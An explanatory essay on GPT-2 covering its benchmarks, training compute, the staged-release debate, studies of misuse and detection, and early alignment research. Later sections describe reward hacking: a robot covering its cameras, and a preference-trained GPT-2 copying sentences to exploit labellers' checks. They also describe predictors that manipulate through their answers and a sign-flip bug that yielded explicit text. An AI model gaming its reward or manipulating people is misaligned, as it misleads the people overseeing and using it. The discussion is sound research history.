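The exception is One Billion Word, whose sentences are in random order, so a model gains nothing from a long context. GPT-2 reached 63.24% accuracy on LAMBADA after OpenAI filtered out very common words such as "the". Without the filter it scored 52.66%, and often continued the sentence sensibly with a word that could not end it.

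The results on other tasks were much more mixed. For reading comprehension, OpenAI gave GPT-2 a document, a conversation about it and the marker "A:", and took the text that followed as the answer. GPT-2 got an F1 score of 55 on the CoQA dataset, matching or beating three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. A system based on BERT was close to the human score of 89. Some of GPT-2's success came from simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

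To get a summary of a news article, OpenAI added "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after the text and kept the first three sentences that GPT-2 generated. These summaries averaged 21.40 on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.55. The summaries often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. But without "TL;DR:" the score fell to 15.03, so the prompt did change what the model was doing. I would give that drop more weight than the score itself, because it is the clearest evidence in the paper that ordinary words can select a task.

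Translation gave the most surprising result. OpenAI had filtered non-English pages out of WebText, and a later check found only 10 MB of French in it, about 500 times less than earlier work on translation without paired texts had used. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English when prompted with a few example translations. The best system trained without paired texts scored 33.5. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing words one by one from a dictionary.

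On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 got 4.1% right, while systems that could search for documents got 30 to 50%. The smallest of the four models did no better than 1.0%, the score for always giving the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-2's accuracy was much higher, at 63.1%, on the 1% of questions where it gave its answer the highest probability. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* with 83.4% probability, and wrongly named California as the largest US state by area with 59.2%.

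Radford and colleagues concluded that zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" in practice.

### Checking for memorised answers

GPT-2's training set, WebText, contained 8 million web pages, so some of the test material was bound to be in it. OpenAI searched WebText for every run of eight words in the test sets. On average, 3.2% of a test set's runs appeared in WebText, while 5.9% appeared in the dataset's own training set. For One Billion Word, the overlap with its own training set was 13.2%.

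The overlap had little effect on GPT-2's scores. Leaving out every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. About 15% of CoQA's news documents were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those, which added at most one point to its overall score. CoQA's questions and answers came out after the cutoff for WebText's links, so GPT-2 could not have memorised them. Memorisation of test items does not seem to explain the main results, although eight-word matching misses paraphrases, and Radford and colleagues recommended better methods for finding near-copies.

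### How much computation these models took

Size helped on nearly every test, and size costs computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, lists these models with the following training compute:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, big | June 2017 | 213 million | 4.5 million sentence pairs | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ |
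| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | 800 million words | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | 340 million | 3.3 billion words | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens processed | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Training compute rose about 250-fold in the 20 months from the Transformer to GPT-2. At Epoch's trend for notable AI models of all kinds, 4.4-fold a year since 2010, it would have risen about 12-fold. The rise is still about 80-fold if measured from the 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that Vaswani and colleagues estimated for their big model.

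Language Transformers could grow this fast because they started far below the largest training runs. Epoch lists a 2016 Google system for designing image networks at 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 300 times the Transformer's compute, and an image model from May 2018 at 8.7 × 10²¹, more than four times GPT-2's. It also lists GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.3 × 10¹⁹ that Vaswani and colleagues gave for GNMT from English to German. The higher figure appears to be for the version Google used in its products and to include a rough multiplier of about 30 for that version's much larger training set. GNMT is therefore weak evidence that an earlier language system used more compute than GPT-2, but the image systems support the general point without it.

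A simple formula gives a check on such estimates. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its methods, training compute for a Transformer is approximately

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the network makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. For GPT-3, $6\times(1.75\times10^{11})\times(3\times10^{11})$ is 3.15 × 10²³, very close to the listed figure.

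The same calculation gives different results from two of Epoch's other entries. GPT's training took 100 passes through roughly a billion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, four times the listed value. OpenAI's announcement of GPT gave 0.96 petaflop-days, or 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the higher estimate is probably right. ELMo's LSTM layers have about 75 million parameters and were trained for ten passes through about 800 million words, which gives 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch lists 3.3 × 10¹⁵, about a thousand times less. Even the entries that Epoch labels "Speculative" should be accurate to within a factor of about 30, so its ELMo figure looks like a mistake. Neither correction changes the rise from the Transformer to GPT-2.

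In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported beating GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests after training a model for 3.04 hours on eight H100 GPUs, at a cost of about 73 dollars. In the same statement, quoted by Willison (2026), he put the cost of training the original at about 43,000 dollars, based on 32 of Google's TPU chips running for a week at 8 dollars an hour each. The cost has therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

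Cheaper hardware accounts for only part of this. Eight H100s running at 30 to 50% of their peak speed do roughly 3 to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in three hours, about a fiftieth of Epoch's figure for GPT-2. By that rough calculation, better data and training methods contributed more than the fall in the price of each operation.

### Forecasting how far compute would grow

In OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017. They thought it worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of the day.

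Ryan Carey replied in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018) that the trend would soon become unaffordable. Training runs were growing much faster than hardware was getting cheaper, so spending had to make up the difference, and he expected the trend to last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. Ben Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018) that the trend could even be a reason to expect slower progress. If recent advances had needed that much extra compute, each unit of compute had achieved less than people thought, and progress might slow once budgets stopped growing so fast.

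Carey was right about the trend, which would have produced training runs of around 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025 if it had continued. The largest in Epoch AI's table is 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch estimates that compute for the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, through more chips (1.7-fold), longer training (1.5-fold) and faster chips (1.4-fold).

The original trend also depended heavily on the estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. Epoch now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only 1,400 times AlexNet's, which gives a doubling time of about six months. Epoch's lower estimate probably leaves out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to produce its training data.

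Garfinkel's warning has held up less well, because progress did not slow when the growth of compute did. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). However, the effects of algorithms and compute are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so some algorithmic gains may be large only because compute also grew.

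### From compute to abilities

A compute forecast says little about what the resulting models can do. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu supplied part of the missing link in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on datasets of increasing size. In each case the error followed a power law,

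$$\text{error}\propto m^{-\beta}$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. With $\beta=0.35$, halving the error takes about seven times as much data. With 0.07, near which language modelling fell, it takes about 20,000 times as much.

This was the closest anyone had come to a scaling law before 2020. A team could train small networks, fit the curve and estimate the error of a larger one. Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. Gundlach and colleagues' later comparison of LSTMs and Transformers is evidence against that as a general rule, although it varied compute, not data alone. The 2017 curves gave no formula for dividing a fixed compute budget between a larger network and more data.

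Radford and colleagues thought GPT-2's results fitted the same pattern, with much more noise on individual tasks. But four models gave little basis for prediction. A power law fitted to the smallest and largest models' losses on Penn Treebank gives a perplexity of about 15 at GPT-3's size. GPT-3 scored 20.5, a smaller improvement over GPT-2 than the curve predicted.

Most forecasts about abilities came from expert judgement. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When asked about automating every job, the researchers gave a figure of 120 years, although the two should be close. Because the wording changed the answers so much, it seems the researchers did not base their dates on a settled model. Their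 forecasts for nearer tasks were more useful. They expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, and language models could do so by 2023.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubted that better prediction would lead to understanding. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), he gave GPT-2 simple situations to complete. In one, somebody puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. He argued that the model had learned how words go together without learning how the world works, and that the field needed a different approach. He described GPT-2's failures accurately, but they were poor evidence about larger models, since later ones trained on the same principle handle such questions easily.

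Researchers still disagree about how closely a model's abilities track its skill at prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. He proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Kaplan's figures show a limit of this measure, since three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The companies now train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and pretraining loss does not measure what that adds.

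In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published scaling laws that related a Transformer's loss to its parameters, data and compute. OpenAI followed in May with GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-2 scored 32.4%, according to Understanding AI. The scaling laws had forecast a lower loss, but they provided no way to predict such a score.

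## What GPT-2 meant for publication and safety research

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest of the model's four sizes. It held back the larger models, the training code and the WebText dataset because it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher who opposed the decision, wrote that no AI lab had previously refused to open-source its work in the name of safety. GPT-2 also mattered to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, because it differed from the systems they had mostly pictured.

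### The dispute over withholding the model

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, phishing and abusive posts. People could already write all of these by hand, so the concern was mainly that GPT-2 would make them cheaper to produce. The model could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, and about half of its samples were reasonable on topics common on the web, such as Brexit. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water.

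OpenAI knew that other groups could build the same model. It hoped to limit how many would publish it at first and give researchers and the public time to prepare. It also wanted to try out rules for publishing risky research, but admitted "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that if researchers ever built general AI, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that the field had none yet.

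Zhang made the opposing case in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons protects no one from fallout. He therefore wanted as many people as possible to know what GPT-2 could do. But the Photoshop comparison misses part of OpenAI's worry. A language model can fill a forum with thousands of different comments, while a forger edits one photograph at a time. Readers who know that such software exists still can't tell which comments are fake.

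Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He wrote that none of the samples could be "directly misused by a malicious agent". This evidence became weaker when Alec Radford, GPT-2's lead author, pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. Zhang added a correction saying that the right ones were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories".

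His argument about research is more convincing. Researchers use each other's code and models to check results and develop new work, and he feared that other labs would copy OpenAI's secrecy. He accepted that a short delay might make sense for an especially risky model, if OpenAI committed to a release date.

Other critics objected to the publicity. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, and many of them described the model as too dangerous to release. The Next Web suggested a more accurate headline: "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator." Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded OpenAI's intentions but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

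### The staged release

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing the models from smallest to largest with time between to study their effects. It later acknowledged in its *gpt-2* code repository that it had miscounted the parameters.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters, as first stated | Corrected | Released with it |
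|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Samples from all four models, part of WebText |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | Report on social impacts, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Software for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI gave four outside institutions early access to the larger models, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Cornell studied how readers respond to GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied its use by extremists. The University of Oregon examined bias and the University of Texas at Austin examined detection. Partners had to submit manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission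 only on safety grounds.

Outside testers with early access to a model are not fully independent, because they may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. For this reason, the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

### How long it took others to copy GPT-2

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in about a week on Google's TPU chips and planned to publish it. In June 2019 he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The model was also much weaker than he had thought. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, he reported a perplexity of 109.47 on LAMBADA, where GPT-2 scored 8.63, and 202.29 on Penn Treebank, where GPT-2 scored 36.51. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and attributed the gap to differences in his training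 setup.

Two months later, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2*, subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. That same month, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters.

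Withholding the model delayed a public equivalent by about six months. That fits the critics' view that others could copy GPT-2, but Leahy's result shows that having the published description and enough hardware did not guarantee success. OpenAI had expected only a delay. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review, "I don't think a staged release was particularly useful in this case", though she thought it might set a useful precedent.

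By November other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI went ahead with the last stage as planned to provide "a test case of a full staged release". By then the schedule was more useful as a trial of the method than as protection. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report, later described in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) how a leak can also undermine a staged release. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion first offered it only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

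### How convincing and detectable the text was

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a person picked out the more readable continuations. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. Because a person selected the continuations, the test does not show what GPT-2 could do alone and in bulk.

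Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without human selection. They took 300 stories from each of the three larger models and used software to remove stray advertisements and similar text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

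OpenAI took the small gain as a reason to release the largest model. This was a reasonable judgement of the added risk, because the 774-million-parameter model was already public, but it doesn't establish whether releasing that model had been safe. The study also used a single news event, and its participants were better educated and more Democratic than the US population.

Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away, which suggests that a false story can seem credible even when readers see errors in it. However, readers can find a story credible without being persuaded by it. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) found that people largely could not tell GPT-2's text from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy.

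The Middlebury researchers asked whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned it separately on white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist texts. They then prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and used the last sentence of each output as the next prompt, until they had four passages to join into one text. They generated about 50 such texts per ideology.

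Each version quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and an algorithm that grouped texts by topic clearly separated the ideologies. These results only measure word use, and the study did not test whether the propaganda would recruit anyone or whether it saved work compared with copying existing manifestos. The white supremacist version produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, probably because one manifesto quoted such arguments to rebut them.

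OpenAI's detector, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa (itself an improved version of BERT), identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. The test used equal numbers of human and generated texts, each 510 tokens long. Real platforms have a very different mix. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-generated and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it flags 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so 84% of its flags are wrong. OpenAI estimated that a detector would need 99.9 to 99.99% accuracy to be useful in practice.

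The detector was also less accurate on short texts and when it had been trained on text generated with different settings. Fine-tuning GPT-2 could also help evade detection. A simpler detector's accuracy fell to 76% when GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, missed most of Middlebury's generated extremist texts. But it almost never mislabelled human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flags on one account would be good reason to suspect it.

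Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown researchers, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than copying. He was partly right, since researchers without the model could not fine-tune it and test detectors on the results. They could still train detectors on its ordinary output, because OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling setting in May.

It was hard to establish whether delaying GPT-2's full release had prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but little sign that they had the skill or plans to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could miss governments and sophisticated criminals. Misuse may have been low because the staged release worked, but there could be other reasons, such as GPT-2 not being useful enough to bother with.

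Clark looked back on the decision in a 2024 essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). He wrote that people can be right about a future risk but badly wrong about its timing, which is a problem when they use the risk to "justify policy actions in the present". He still supported the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor the effects of AI more systematically.

### What language models changed for alignment

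Much alignment research before GPT-2 was about agents that act in an environment and learn from reward, a number that scores their behaviour. The standard example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author Dario Amodei also worked on GPT-2, is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase, a negative side effect, because its reward covers only dirt. Or it might cover its cameras so that it detects no dirt, which is reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way its designer did not intend. GPT-2, by contrast, was trained only to predict the next token of text that people had already written.

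Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in February 2019 that GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence, because it had learned to do several tasks while being trained only to predict text. If he was right, powerful AI might arrive sooner than researchers had assumed, leaving them less time to work on safety. He did not think GPT-2 itself was close to general intelligence. He compared the best AI of 2019 to "a brain running at 5% capacity", as quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily.

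Sarah Constantin was more sceptical in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). She showed that GPT-2's writing stops making sense when read carefully. The unicorn story, for example, suggests that unicorns may have come from a meeting between a human and a unicorn. Like Gary Marcus's examples, her criticism was fair to GPT-2 but a poor guide to larger models, and Alexander's view of the direction of progress has held up better.

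Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought training AI to predict might make general AI safer. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), he proposed that a system trained this way could serve as an oracle, which answers questions and has no goals of its own. He later added that he was no longer excited about the idea. Companies would also still have a strong incentive to build agents, because an oracle leaves people to take every action themselves.

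In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), Byrnes warned that if a predictor interacts with people and learns how its answers affect them, it may start giving manipulative answers instead of its best predictions. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a story about a similar problem, in which a prediction can cause the event it predicts. For example, if customers ask a trusted machine whether a bank will fail and it says yes, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails because of the prediction.

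GPT-2's training gave it no incentive to change the world to make its predictions more accurate, because the next word in a web page is the same whatever the model predicts. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), John Maxwell added that a predictor might know that a machine called Predict-O-Matic exists and makes accurate forecasts without recognizing that it is that machine. It would then have no reason to plan around its own influence. Both arguments are weaker for recent models, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning on tasks where their actions change the result.

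### Training GPT-2 on human preferences

Some researchers saw language models as a way to tell AI systems what people want. A reward for "a helpful answer" is hard to write as a formula, but a person can compare two answers, and a system that understands language can learn from the comparison. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that AI systems could debate a question in front of a human judge, to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. That plan needs systems that can argue in ordinary language.

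Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took a step towards this at OpenAI, with Irving, Christiano and Amodei among the co-authors. They started from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The method had three steps:

1. GPT-2 generates four texts $y_0,\dots,y_3$ for an input $x$, and a paid labeller picks the best one, $y_b$.
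2. A second copy of GPT-2, the reward model, learns to give each text a score $r(x,y)$. Training maximises the log of the probability it assigns to the labeller's choice, $\log\big(e^{r(x,y_b)}/\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}\big)$.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original GPT-2 to produce texts with a high score.

The third step includes a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary GPT-2. If $\rho$ is the original model and $\pi$ the one in training, the full reward is

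$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a text 1,000 times more probable than under the original model loses about 0.7 points, on a scale where scores typically vary by about 1. Without the penalty, the model produced text that scored well but made no sense, such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

Five thousand comparisons were enough to train the model on style. Labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for descriptive text. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons and kept gathering new ones during training, so that the reward model learned from the trained model's latest output as well as the original's.

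Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news articles and 96% for Reddit posts. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit, although it did skip greetings and other irrelevant openings. On both datasets, labellers slightly preferred a copy of the source's first three sentences to the model's summary.

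Copying made the news summaries more accurate. Of 30 summaries, 29 contained only claims that the article supported, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2. But accuracy does not explain why people would prefer copied sentences to a good human summary. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers mainly checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, the model had learned to exploit the labellers' shortcut, a mild case of the reward hacking described in 2016. The labels were also noisy, with two labellers choosing the same Reddit summary 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

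In one training run, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what labellers liked least. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord that stops a Toyota production line.

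*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by several of the same researchers, described models that did much more than copy. People preferred these models' summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones and to those of much larger models trained only to imitate human summaries. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT in 2022, and preference training became a standard part of building language models.
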